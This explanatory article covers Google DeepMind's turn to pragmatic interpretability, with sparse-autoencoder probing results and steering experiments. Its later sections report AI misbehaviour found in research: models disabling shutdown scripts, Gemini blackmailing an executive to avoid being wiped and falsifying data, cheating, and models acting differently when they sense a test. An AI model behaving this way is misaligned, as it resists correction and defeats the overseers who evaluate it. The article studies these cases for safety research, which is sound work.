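# Google DeepMind's turn to pragmatic interpretability, December 2025

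## Why did the DeepMind team stop aiming for full reverse-engineering?

Pragmatic interpretability is an approach to studying the internal workings of AI models that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team set out in December 2025. Researchers who follow it choose problems for their use to AI safety, check their progress on concrete tasks and take whatever method works. The team, which Neel Nanda leads, had previously aimed at something grander: a complete or near-complete account of how a neural network computes its outputs. On 1 December 2025 Nanda and colleagues announced the change in two posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the reasons and the method. A companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, covers the problems that the team wanted others to take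 up. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.)

The team mainly argued that more interpretability researchers should take a pragmatic approach, because ambitious reverse-engineering had made disappointing progress and useful safety work did not depend on it. By December 2025, the team's own shift had been under way for about a year. Much of the evidence behind it concerns one tool, the sparse autoencoder, which needs explaining first.

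### Activations, probes and dictionaries

A language model does simple arithmetic with billions of numbers called weights, whose values come from training. As the model processes a prompt, each layer produces long lists of intermediate results called activations. Anyone with a copy of the model can read all these numbers, but nobody knows what most of them mean. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers use weights and activations to understand or explain a model's behaviour. In the ambitious form of this work, they try to decode almost everything in the model.

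That hope seemed reasonable around 2020. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with a podcast, Nanda recalled what had drawn him in. Chris Olah's work on image models had found individual neurons that responded to curves. Nanda had then studied a small model that did modular addition (clock arithmetic) and, by examining its weights, found an unexpected algorithm built on Fourier transforms. These results made it seem possible to take the approach very far.

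Language models turned out to be messier, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations, with the directions overlapping.

The simplest method is a linear probe. The researcher collects examples with and without some property, records the model's activations, and fits a weighted sum of them that separates the two groups. Probes take very little compute to run, but the researcher has to know in advance what to look for. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations while the model runs to strengthen a behaviour, or subtract to weaken it. Nanda and collaborators had found, for instance, that refusal of harmful requests depends largely on one direction, and that a model stops refusing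 when that direction is removed.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labelled examples. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, which it learns for itself. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, it turns a list of activations $x$ into a much longer list $f(x)$ and back again:

$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

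Each entry of $f(x)$ gives the strength of one dictionary item, or latent, and the function $\sigma$ sets the weak entries to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions that the latents stand for. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert f(x)\rVert_0,$$

where the left-hand term is the error in the reconstruction, the right-hand term counts the latents in use, and $\lambda$ sets the price of each extra one.

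This formula doesn't measure whether a direction has a readable meaning. The hope is that sparse directions will also be readable, since most concepts are irrelevant to most text. Sparse directions often are readable, but Nanda gave 80,000 Hours an example of sparsity making a latent harder to interpret. Suppose a model represents both "starts with E" and "elephant". A faithful dictionary would switch on both latents for the word "elephant". Training rewards switching on only one, so the SAE may instead learn a latent for "starts with E, except elephant". Researchers call this feature absorption.

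SAEs became something of a craze in 2024, and the DeepMind team was heavily involved. That July, Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. Nanda estimated that the project took about 20 petabytes of storage and as much computing as training GPT-3, which is a lot for interpretability research.

### The March 2025 test

SAE research was hard to evaluate because no list of a model's true concepts exists to check a dictionary against. Researchers mostly reported how well their dictionaries reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, but nobody could say what score would be good enough for a task such as catching a deceptive model. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team reported a different kind of test, in which they compared SAEs with a simple alternative on a task defined without reference to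 interpretability.

The task was to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt from the activations of Gemma 2 9B IT, a chat model with nine billion parameters. Some of the prompts contained jailbreaks, wordings that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. A harmful request was labeled "harmful" whether or not the model refused it.

The team expected SAE probes to do especially well on out-of-distribution data, meaning prompts that differ in kind from the training examples. An ordinary linear probe uses every activation at once and can learn correlations that hold only in the training data. A probe restricted to a few readable SAE latents, for things like danger or violence, should learn fewer of these. So the SAE probe might do slightly worse on familiar prompts but better on unfamiliar ones, which are the ones that matter for a safety monitor.

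Smith and colleagues took harmful prompts from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. They added jailbreaks to some of the harmful prompts and turned some alarming texts into innocent tasks, such as counting the words. This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. Another 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent tasks that weren't in the training set. The researchers read the activations at layer 20, where probes worked most reliably.

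The linear probe separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 out of distribution. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

SAE probes did worse, and in the opposite pattern to what the team had predicted. A probe on a single latent could not fit the training set. A probe on about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse out of distribution. The team wondered whether this was because the SAEs had been trained on web text rather than conversation, so they fine-tuned the SAEs on chats. This closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

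One further measurement is, to my reading of the numbers aside, the most telling of the set.

The team trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations rather than the activations themselves. The probe's performance barely fell on familiar prompts, by about 0.002. On unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) prompts, it fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the fine-tuned ones. Since this probe could use everything in the reconstruction, the restriction to a few latents cannot explain the drop. The reconstruction was missing part of the signal that mattered most on unfamiliar prompts.

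Smith and colleagues acknowledged that the result proves less about SAEs in general than the scores suggest. They came to doubt their premise that a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe out of distribution. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple function of a few basic concepts, in which case even a flawless dictionary would need many latents to express it. Or it may be simple, but current SAEs learn those concepts badly or miss some of them. Or the dictionary may represent spurious patterns in the data as neatly as the real signal, so that a sparse probe would not favor the signal. Better training could fix only some of these faults, and the experiment could not show which were present. An SAE also could not have beaten the linear probe on this task, because the linear probe was already at the ceiling. The team had allowed for this and would have counted an SAE that came close while working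 differently as a success.

SAEs did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the datasets. When the researchers looked at the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, one of the best responded to question marks, because the harmful prompts were all instructions and only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team fixed this and similar flaws before the final comparison, which also helped the linear probe and so biased the comparison somewhat against SAEs.

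The team then deprioritised fundamental SAE research. It did not call SAEs useless, and it said that the probing result alone would not have justified the decision. It gave more weight to the wider evidence. Other groups had also found SAEs disappointing for probing, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model), and the few clear wins over simple methods came mostly from rather contrived settings.

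### Did other tests agree?

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) is the broadest of the parallel studies, though it is not fully independent of the DeepMind study because Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-authored both. It tested probes under difficult conditions: scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and a shift between training and test data. SAE probes won on some datasets. More importantly, SAEs added almost nothing for someone who already had the simple methods, since toolkits that included SAEs did not consistently beat toolkits without them. Simple methods also exposed flawed datasets as well as SAEs did, which somewhat weakens the question-mark example.

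A later paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), tested whether SAE dictionaries contain the true directions in the data. The researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some directions were common and most were rare, as in real models, three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. These three still explained about 71% of the variance in the data, which would normally pass as a decent score, so the reconstruction score did not reveal the failure. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43% of the directions, and 99.9% in an easier version where every direction was equally common.

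Korznikov and colleagues then compared real SAEs with constrained ones whose dictionary directions had to stay near their random starting points. The constrained SAEs scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's factual associations. These close scores are less damaging to SAEs than they look, because the constraint left a lot of room for learning. Each direction needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which leaves up to 36% of its squared length free, and that is plenty in a space of 2,304 dimensions. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to about 0.6, although probing held up. They present the result as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves, which seems right.

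The best case for SAEs accepts most of these results. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, point out that the failures come from tasks where the researcher names a concept beforehand and tries to detect it or steer towards it, while the successes come from tasks where the aim is to find an unknown concept. In one such success, SAEs proposed features of news headlines that predict how many people click, and the proposals beat those from other methods. In another, Anthropic researchers using a close relative of SAEs found that a model writing a couplet already represented "rabbit" as a rhyme before it began the second line. Mistakes do less harm in this kind of work because a researcher can check a proposed concept directly against the data, and after that no longer needs the latent.

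Peng and colleagues drew their distinction after the results were in, so it organises the evidence more than it predicts anything. Their explanation for the failures is also a little hasty. They note that a reconstruction holds less information than the original activations, but discarding the right information can help a probe generalise, which is what the DeepMind team had hoped would happen. Still, the distinction fits the cases well, and the team had reached much the same view. In the December post, Google DeepMind called SAEs a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, but advised anyone who already knows what to study to build a dataset instead. How much of safety work is discovery remains in dispute.

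The team kept supplying SAEs to other researchers after it stopped focusing its own research on improving them. Eighteen days after that post, Google DeepMind released many more SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which covers every size of the Gemma 3 family up to 27 billion parameters. The release involved about 110 petabytes of data and was, to the company's knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab. On the forum, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeated that the team had deprioritised fundamental research on such tools and hoped the community would find them useful. McDougall and colleagues attributed the release to a surge of work using SAEs to study complex behaviour.

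### The rest of the case against full reverse-engineering

The argument was only partly about SAEs. Google DeepMind listed several obstacles to fully explaining a network, and the most basic is that dictionaries leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing. Larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, so at least some of it is content the dictionary missed rather than meaningless noise.

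Researchers often disable a component to find out what it does, but self-repair can make the results misleading. Other parts of a language model can compensate for the disabled component, so one that matters may appear unimportant.

The way people now use models also makes full reverse-engineering harder. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought, the text it produces before its answer, and an agent also calls tools and reacts to the results. Each word involves a random draw and affects everything after it. Explaining how a network produces one word is already hard, and it is only a small part of explaining why an agent did something over thousands of words. Many standard techniques fail here because they need to trace an effect smoothly from output back to input, and the random draws interrupt the trace.

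The team pictures networks as having some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also contribute to performance. Interpretability research had made progress on the legible structure but very little on the tail. If this picture is right, each step towards a complete account takes more work than the last, while most of the practical benefit may come early. The team offers this as an interpretation in the December post and says the pivot does not depend on it.

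Models had also become more worth studying. With earlier ones, safety researchers had little to study besides hypotheticals. By 2025, models showed reward hacking (scoring well on a task by cheating), hints of scheming, and evaluation awareness (recognizing that they are being tested). Researchers had also become better at building model organisms, which are models with a deliberately implanted property, such as a hidden goal, so that the right answer is known. A team could now try its methods on something close to the real problem. When Anthropic wanted to suppress evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a simple steering vector worked, and SAEs did no better.

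### Nanda's change of mind

Nanda had given much of this explanation months before the December posts. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he described moving from "idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism". He still thought it had been right to find out how far the ambitious programme could go, though it had not worked out very well.

Nanda gave the example of asking a model which sport Michael Jordan plays. The model looks up the fact, but it also gives some weight to the word "Jordan", to how common basketball is as an answer, and to the need to reply in English. A full explanation would have to account for all of these influences in every answer. He compared this to knowing a person well enough to say that they are speaking 1% faster because they slept half an hour less than usual.

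Researchers had hoped to understand nearly everything in a model so that they could argue that too little remained unexplained to hide a deception. Nanda no longer expected interpretability to support that argument, and he did not expect any other method to either. By his own summary, he had moved from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal to seeing a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal". He did not want anyone to take this as a reason to cut investment in the field.

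He had also grown warier of elegant findings. One of his own papers had reported what looked like good evidence for a hypothesis about a small model, and follow-up work showed that parts of it were wrong. A method's value is harder to dispute when it finds a model's hidden goal faster than rival methods do. He cited an Anthropic exercise in which teams competed to do that and a team with SAEs won, although SAEs had done poorly by the same task-based standard in March.

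### How far the claim goes

In its post, the Google DeepMind team called reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and granted that it might succeed with time and investment. The team did not say that this work should stop, but judged that the next researcher deciding what to work on would probably do more good with a safety-relevant task on a modern model. That judgement depends on how many people already work on each approach, which the team admitted it found hard to tell. Its sense was that most of the field favoured curiosity-driven basic science, a wider category than reverse-engineering. Members of the team also disagreed about how much of that science to keep.

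The team also wanted work that would be useful within about ten years, and it gave particular weight to the possibility of AGI in two to five years. Someone confident that AGI is much further away has less reason to hurry, although the team thought that frequent feedback speeds up research on any timescale.

The argument also has a gap, because its most detailed evidence is about SAEs. The team says in its December post that SAEs have far too much approximation error to count as reverse-engineering, and that they describe what a network represents, not how it computes. The poor results from SAEs are therefore evidence against the most popular route to a full account. They are weaker evidence against routes that nobody has tried at the same scale. For those, the case rests on the general obstacles and on the team's judgement of a few years' progress.

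The post's more contentious demand, by its own description, is that ambitious work be judged like all other work, by its results on tasks, with no credit for a lower approximation error. That test could end a programme that might need a decade before it beats a linear probe at anything. In the interview, Nanda answered that a method that will be useful in two years is probably already doing something useful. He said the opposite view could be true but is nearly unfalsifiable, because its holders can always say that parity with probes is another year away. The interpretability researcher Leo Gao published a defence of full understanding four days after the post.

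## How is a pragmatic interpretability project supposed to work?

When interpretability research is judged by its results on tasks, the choice of tasks matters a lot. The systems that most worry safety researchers do not exist yet, and researchers can easily do well on a test that has little to do with those systems. Google DeepMind's procedure is mostly an attempt to avoid such tests.

### From a theory of change to a task

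A project starts from a theory of change, an account of how the work could help AGI go well. Suppose the researchers want to catch an AI that is scheming against its developers. That is too broad to work on, so they pick a stepping-stone goal, or North Star, such as identifying hidden goals in powerful future systems. They can't test this directly, so they look for a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that gives feedback on progress towards the North Star. In this case, one group might train a secret goal into a model, and another group that doesn't know the goal would try to extract it.

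The same worry about scheming could lead to a different North Star, such as detecting deception. The proxy task might then be to catch models lying in natural settings, for example about having faked a test. The team is warier of this task because researchers would first have to establish that their examples involve something like deception. It thinks it would be reasonable to hold off on lie detection until better examples are available.

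In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the day after the posts came out, Nanda explained why a project needs both an objective task and a North Star. The task helps researchers find out whether an insight is true. Many true insights are useless, and the North Star is meant to filter those out. He also wanted problems where interpretability researchers have an advantage over other safety researchers, such as skill in working with activations or experience in working out why a model did something.

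The team judges a proxy task by whether success on it would change your mind about progress towards the North Star. Lowering an SAE's reconstruction error fails this test, because the team sees no clear North Star that this would advance.

Once researchers have a task, they try every method that might apply, starting with those that take the least effort. They design a new method only when the standard ones don't work well enough, and it then has to outperform them. Such comparisons matter most when a project's contribution is a method. When the contribution is an explanation, the proxy task can be as simple as testing a prediction that could turn out false, such as "if this is why the model deceives, this small change to the prompt will stop it". Google DeepMind thinks that most safety-relevant contributions are methods, since facts about a model very different from future systems are rarely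 useful in themselves.

A proxy task that starts out useful can also stop tracking the goal once researchers optimise for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The team's example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss every strategic deception. Researchers are therefore supposed to keep looking for flaws in their own results, test them on different data and replace the task if it no longer tracks the goal.

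The DeepMind team found a fault of this kind in one of its favourite examples, the Anthropic exercise in which teams hunted for a model's hidden goal. A small fraction of the dataset given to those teams consisted of the obviously suspicious documents used to implant the goal. Some of the solutions therefore amounted to an elaborate text search, which the DeepMind team doubts would work on a real misaligned model. This is also a reason for some caution about the SAE team's win.

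Researchers can sometimes make a proxy more realistic by adding a handicap. People could not judge the outputs of a superhuman model, so to imitate studying one, researchers might avoid reading a model's outputs and show them only to a weaker model. In other cases, the team would rather wait. For example, it considers detecting deception in models that reason in vectors instead of text extremely important, but it is too unsure what such models will look like to study the problem productively now.

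### A focused project: Claude Sonnet 4.5

In what the team calls a focused project, the North Star and the proxy task come first and drive the research. Its main example is Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. People want to measure how well aligned future models are, so the North Star is to stop models acting differently when tested. The proxy task is to take a current model that does act differently and see whether one can suppress the difference. (The real project had begun as curiosity about what steering would do, so this account is somewhat tidied up.)

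According to Google DeepMind, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the new model and measured 0% misalignment, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Subtracting a steering vector for evaluation awareness raised the figure to roughly 8%.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* supports both numbers, but the 8% needs context. The test used 100 artificial scenarios that tempted the model to do something unethical, such as deleting files that incriminated it. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, and it said the situation looked like a test more than 80% of the time.

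To make a steering vector, the researchers wrote a pair of contrasting prompts. One stated that the assistant was undergoing testing through a simulated conversation, and the other that it was having a conversation with a user. They recorded the activations $h$ at the last token of each prompt (a token is a word or part of a word), took the difference, and subtracted a multiple of it at every position while the model worked through a scenario:

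$$v=h_{\text{test}}-h_{\text{real}},\qquad h_t\leftarrow h_t-\alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Anthropic tried four vectors of this kind and ten SAE latents for related ideas, such as fake or suspicious content and living in a simulation. Suppressing any of the fourteen made the model mention tests less often, but only some led to misbehaviour. The highest rate was 8–9%, and most vectors gave 5% or less. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11% of the time without steering.

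So 8% is the highest result from fourteen attempts, at strengths the researchers tuned by hand to make the effects as visible as possible without garbling the output, and it doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave if it believed the scenarios were real. The effect also varied a lot between tests. Steering produced one or a few misaligned responses on 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and none on a test about financial crime. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on evaluation awareness, but that the model was also genuinely fairly aligned.

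The comparison with SAEs is looser than the December post suggests. Google DeepMind wrote that the best method was a vector from a single pair of prompts, but Anthropic had not designed its experiment to rank the methods. It gave all the SAE vectors the same length and let the lengths of the prompt-pair vectors vary, so the two kinds were not tested on equal terms. In a further experiment, in which another model ran longer audits, two vectors stood out for increasing several kinds of concerning behaviour. One came from the SAE latent for fake or suspicious content, and the other from a pair of prompts about fictional and real scenarios. These results suggest that SAEs had no clear advantage over a pair of sentences that takes almost no effort to write. SAEs did help with discovery, since Anthropic had found that latents for things like fake content became more active on these tests as training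 progressed.

Even a clean result would leave a confounder, another possible cause of the same effect. Suppose Sonnet 4.5 would never misbehave in real use, but the vector mixes the idea of being tested with the idea of behaving well. Subtracting the vector would then create the misbehaviour instead of uncovering it. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but considers it important to check. Anthropic could not rule it out but thought it less likely because the prompts do not refer to good or bad behaviour.

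Anthropic also suppressed ten random SAE latents at the same strength as the chosen ones, and these produced no misaligned actions. This control addresses the concern that any strong enough disturbance would make the model misbehave, but it does less to rule out a vector with mixed content. In one steered response, the model deleted incriminating files without the reasoning that usually accompanies such an act, and Anthropic thought the steering might have degraded its reasoning. Unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model give some support to the intended interpretation. Among those that did not mention a test, the activity of four of the latents weakly predicted which were misaligned.

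### Does this proxy still track the goal?

Evaluation awareness is now very common in frontier models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this without changing its behavior, so Anthropic also uses a narrower measure, in which an investigator with interpretability tools looks for awareness that shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts met this narrower standard, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5.

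How often a model mentions being tested would now be a poor proxy for evaluation awareness. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. A steering method could eliminate the mentions and leave most of the awareness in place, which is the same problem that lie detectors have.

It is also unclear whether the belief "this is a test" is always the right thing to suppress. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compares how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they thought they were being tested. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation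 made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did, with correct and incorrect descriptions shifting the results substantially in opposite directions.

A small experiment on another model had a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, and Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of attempts to 7%. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one environment, and the added line reveals some of the test's purpose as well as its existence, so it doesn't really contradict the OpenAI result. The North Star is still to get models to behave the same way in and out of tests, but the proxy task probably has to include what a model takes a test to be about.

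### Exploratory projects and the two-week limit

In an exploratory project, researchers follow their curiosity and use a proxy task at the end as a check. Google DeepMind advises starting somewhere likely to be useful under several theories of change, such as how reasoning models compute their answers or why deployed models deceive people. Its advice leaves out toy models, very small language models and purpose-built model organisms because it's too easy to study quirks that won't generalise, so projects on those need a stronger case from the start.

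The researchers then set a time limit. The team aims for two weeks, which it calls ambitious, and allows longer for slow work such as developing new architectures. Every few days they are supposed to stop and ask what they have found. When the time is up, they look for an objective task that their insight helps with, even if they only thought of the task afterwards. If they can't find one, they try another approach or drop the project. They can extend the limit once, for another fixed period.

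The check should not rely on interpretability's own concepts. Showing that an SAE latent has some causal effect and seems to represent evaluation awareness is weak evidence. It is better to show that steering with a vector made from test-related prompts increases blackmail. In one project the team supervised, researchers studying hallucination found latents that seemed to respond to names the model knew facts about. They checked this by steering with the latents, which could make a model invent facts about things it didn't know or say "I don't know" to easy questions. Many interventions can disrupt a model's "I don't know", but this one was informative because the search that found the latents had made no reference to refusing to answer.

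The most detailed example examines what a model learns when its developers train it to reason. The researchers compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from and measured how much their predictions differed at each token. The predictions were mostly similar, but they differed greatly at the start of certain sentences, especially those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model was about to backtrack. When the base model continued from "Wait", it was also decent at backtracking. Perhaps the base model already had the skill but didn't use it at the right times.

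To test the idea, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, a paper with Nanda among its authors, built a hybrid of the two models. They used a very small SAE to sort the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result, and trained one steering vector per type for the base model. The base model then writes the answer, with the reasoning model running alongside. Where the two agree on the next token, nothing happens. Where they disagree, the SAE picks a type of reasoning from the reasoning model's activations, and the matching vector steers the base model towards it. The score is the share of the gap in accuracy that the hybrid closes:

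$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{hybrid}-\text{base}}{\text{reasoning}-\text{base}}$$

In the version published in 2026, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap on three sets of maths problems for four models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts. They steered only about 5–12% of the tokens on average. For models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, the paper reports that the hybrids closed 11% of the gap. That figure seems to include one model with mixed training, and the four trained only by imitation average about 8%.

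The original hunch was right about one way of training and mostly wrong about the other. The researchers could not have learned this much from looking at sentences that begin with "Wait". The paper's title covers only the favourable result, and even there the average hides weaker results on harder problems. With the largest reinforcement-trained model, the hybrid closed 94% of the gap on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but 60% and 49% on the two harder sets.

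Venhoff and colleagues also tested which parts of the hybrid mattered, using two of the reinforcement-trained models. The full hybrid closed about 77% of the gap on two of the problem sets. Steering towards a randomly chosen type of reasoning cut this to 20–28%, and replacing the learned vectors with random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model. These controls make it hard to argue that just any steering would have worked. The low scores for imitators are harder to interpret. Those models may have learned new ways of reasoning, or, as the researchers acknowledge, the method may not have found good vectors for them.

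Some projects fall between focused and exploratory, and the team recommends them for people early in their careers. Researchers begin in a promising setting with a tentative task and change it after a few days if they find something better. The team did this with transcripts from the reinforcement learning of Gemini 3 Pro, looking for odd behaviour and signs of evaluation awareness. It found some of both, including a transcript in which a model wrote "My trust in reality is fading". The team says this work was much less productive before it had a North Star in mind.

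### Simple methods first

Google DeepMind calls its preference for simple tools "method minimalism". It thinks interpretability researchers, including its own, have a strong bias towards fancy techniques, and it advises spending a few days on prompting, steering and probes before trying anything more elaborate. Complicated methods are still welcome if they beat the simple ones on a task that matters.

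The team's 2025 study of shutdown resistance did not use the models' internals. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had built a test in which a model solves maths problems in a computer terminal and learns that the machine will shut down before the model has finished. The model can prevent this by disabling a script, and some models did so even when told to allow the shutdown, which looks like self-preservation.

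Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown while working on maths problems. The researchers first read the model's chain of thought. The model appeared confused by instructions to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown, since it could not do both, and it sometimes treated the maths as the main goal. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to give shutdown clear priority, the model no longer resisted. They stopped there because the simplest methods had answered their question.

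The DeepMind team had good evidence that Gemini was not disobeying a clear instruction in order to protect itself. Its motive is less certain, because a model with some drive to finish its tasks might also obey a sufficiently explicit instruction. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, by contrast, OpenAI's reasoning models often resisted even when Palisade tried increasingly forceful prompts, up to one that put shutdown above any other instruction. Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted even with the DeepMind team's clarification. The team could not examine those models' internals, but guessed that training on code had made them inclined to tackle anything that looks like a coding puzzle, such as a script they can disable.

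Palisade later ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. According to *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, resistance varied a lot between models and depended on how strong and clear the instruction was. Surprisingly, models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions. The explanation for Gemini in one environment doesn't account for all of these results, but it did show which variable to test.

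### "Mechanistic or interpretability"

A study that consists of reading a model's text and editing a prompt is not mechanistic interpretability in the usual sense, and the team agrees. Google DeepMind separates the two halves of the term, "mechanistic" (using internals) and "interpretability" (explaining behaviour), which gives four kinds of work:

| | To understand or explain behaviour | For other purposes |
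|---|---|---|
| **With the model's internals** | Mechanistic interpretability: using activations to explain a behaviour | "Model internals": steering Sonnet 4.5, or using probes to monitor for misuse |
| **Without them** | Black-box interpretability: reading the chain of thought in the shutdown study | Standard machine learning |

The team used to work only on research that was both mechanistic and interpretability. It now includes research that is either one, which leaves out only standard machine learning. The team expanded its scope because the two added categories have a good track record. For example, a black-box method called the prefill attack makes a model begin its answer with chosen words such as "My secret plan is" and lets it continue. This turned out to be the best available way to get models to reveal secret knowledge. The team no longer thinks that working with internals is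 inherently more rigorous.

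## Which safety problems did the team want interpretability to work on?

In the companion post, the team applied this method to its own choice of problems. It thinks interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights, including unexpected ones, but weak at being complete or precise. The team therefore set aside the older hope of proving beyond reasonable doubt that a system is aligned, and chose four uses that need only a partial understanding of a model: finding out why a model did something harmful, helping other kinds of safety research, catching dangerous actions as they happen, and influencing what a model learns in training.

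### Scheming or confusion?

The team wanted interpretability to work on the "science of misalignment", which includes telling whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or confused. Suppose a company finds that its model has put a security hole into the code that monitors it. The company needs to raise the alarm and fix the cause thoroughly if the model was scheming, but if it was confused, some precautions still make sense without any need to panic.

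Explaining one incident is much easier than proving a whole model aligned. A proof would have to rule out hidden goals in every situation the model could face, and a single overlooked mechanism would invalidate it. One incident usually has only a few plausible explanations, which make different predictions. If an ambiguous instruction confused the model, for instance, clearer wording should stop the behaviour. Researchers can gather evidence for and against each explanation until one is clearly the best supported. The study of shutdown resistance was a first attempt at this on an easy case.

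A model that schemes rarely and carefully would be a hard case, because its sabotage could pass for an occasional mistake. The team also concedes that this approach doesn't help with a model that seems aligned but might be deceiving everyone, because there is no incident to investigate.

The team returned to the subject in June 2026 with *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*, the first of five posts added to *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, a Google DeepMind series on the forum LessWrong. The post examines three tests in which Gemini often behaves badly. In one, Gemini can blackmail an executive to avoid being wiped. In another, it has to guess a number from unreliable hints and can cheat by opening the file that holds the answer. The third is a set of 40 environments where the task conflicts with ethics, such as completing patient records before an audit when some of the data is missing.

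A second language model read Gemini's full reasoning and judged how Gemini had interpreted the scenario. Gemini behaved better than its average when it described the scenario as a trap or safety test, and worse when it described it as a puzzle or role-play. In one run, it called the scenario "a classic AI ethics test" but still falsified the data, exclaiming about "an incredibly clever puzzle".

So some of these bad results are probably weak evidence of malice. The team found only a correlation, though, and did not show that seeing a test as a puzzle causes a model to act badly. A model that treats a test as a puzzle might also treat real tasks that way. Like the shutdown study, this one relied on the model's text and did not use its internals. The science of misalignment has so far produced useful case studies, but no established tool for deciding whether a real incident was scheming.

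### Why reasoning models defeat the standard tools

These investigations usually involve a long chain of thought, and the team thought the field was badly neglecting how to interpret one. In Google DeepMind's example, a model solving a maths problem spends 50 sentences on a wrong approach, writes "Wait", checks its work, and switches to another approach. After 40 more sentences it reaches the right answer, which it checks and repeats.

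With standard tools, researchers would examine the forward pass (one run through the model's layers, which yields one token) that produced the final answer. But that pass probably just copied the answer from earlier in the text. The hard part may have been noticing the mistake, choosing the new approach or carrying it out, and the tools don't show which.

Part of the difficulty is the amount of computation. A model with about 50 layers can do roughly 100 sequential steps in one forward pass, but about 100,000 in a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens, because each token feeds into the next. Tools that trace a computation back through the layers assume that later layers never affect earlier ones. This holds within one forward pass, but in a chain of thought, later layers help choose the next token, which the earlier layers then process.

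Because each token is chosen at random, researchers also can't trace an output smoothly back to the input. Editing the chain of thought causes problems too. If researchers keep the later text fixed, the model continues from text it would not have written, but letting it write new text may produce something completely different.

The team's preferred answer is to accept the randomness and measure it. To find out how much a sentence $S_i$ matters, researchers let the model finish the problem many times from just after the sentence, and many times from just before it:

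$$I(S_i)=P(\text{correct}\mid S_1,\dots,S_i)-P(\text{correct}\mid S_1,\dots,S_{i-1})$$

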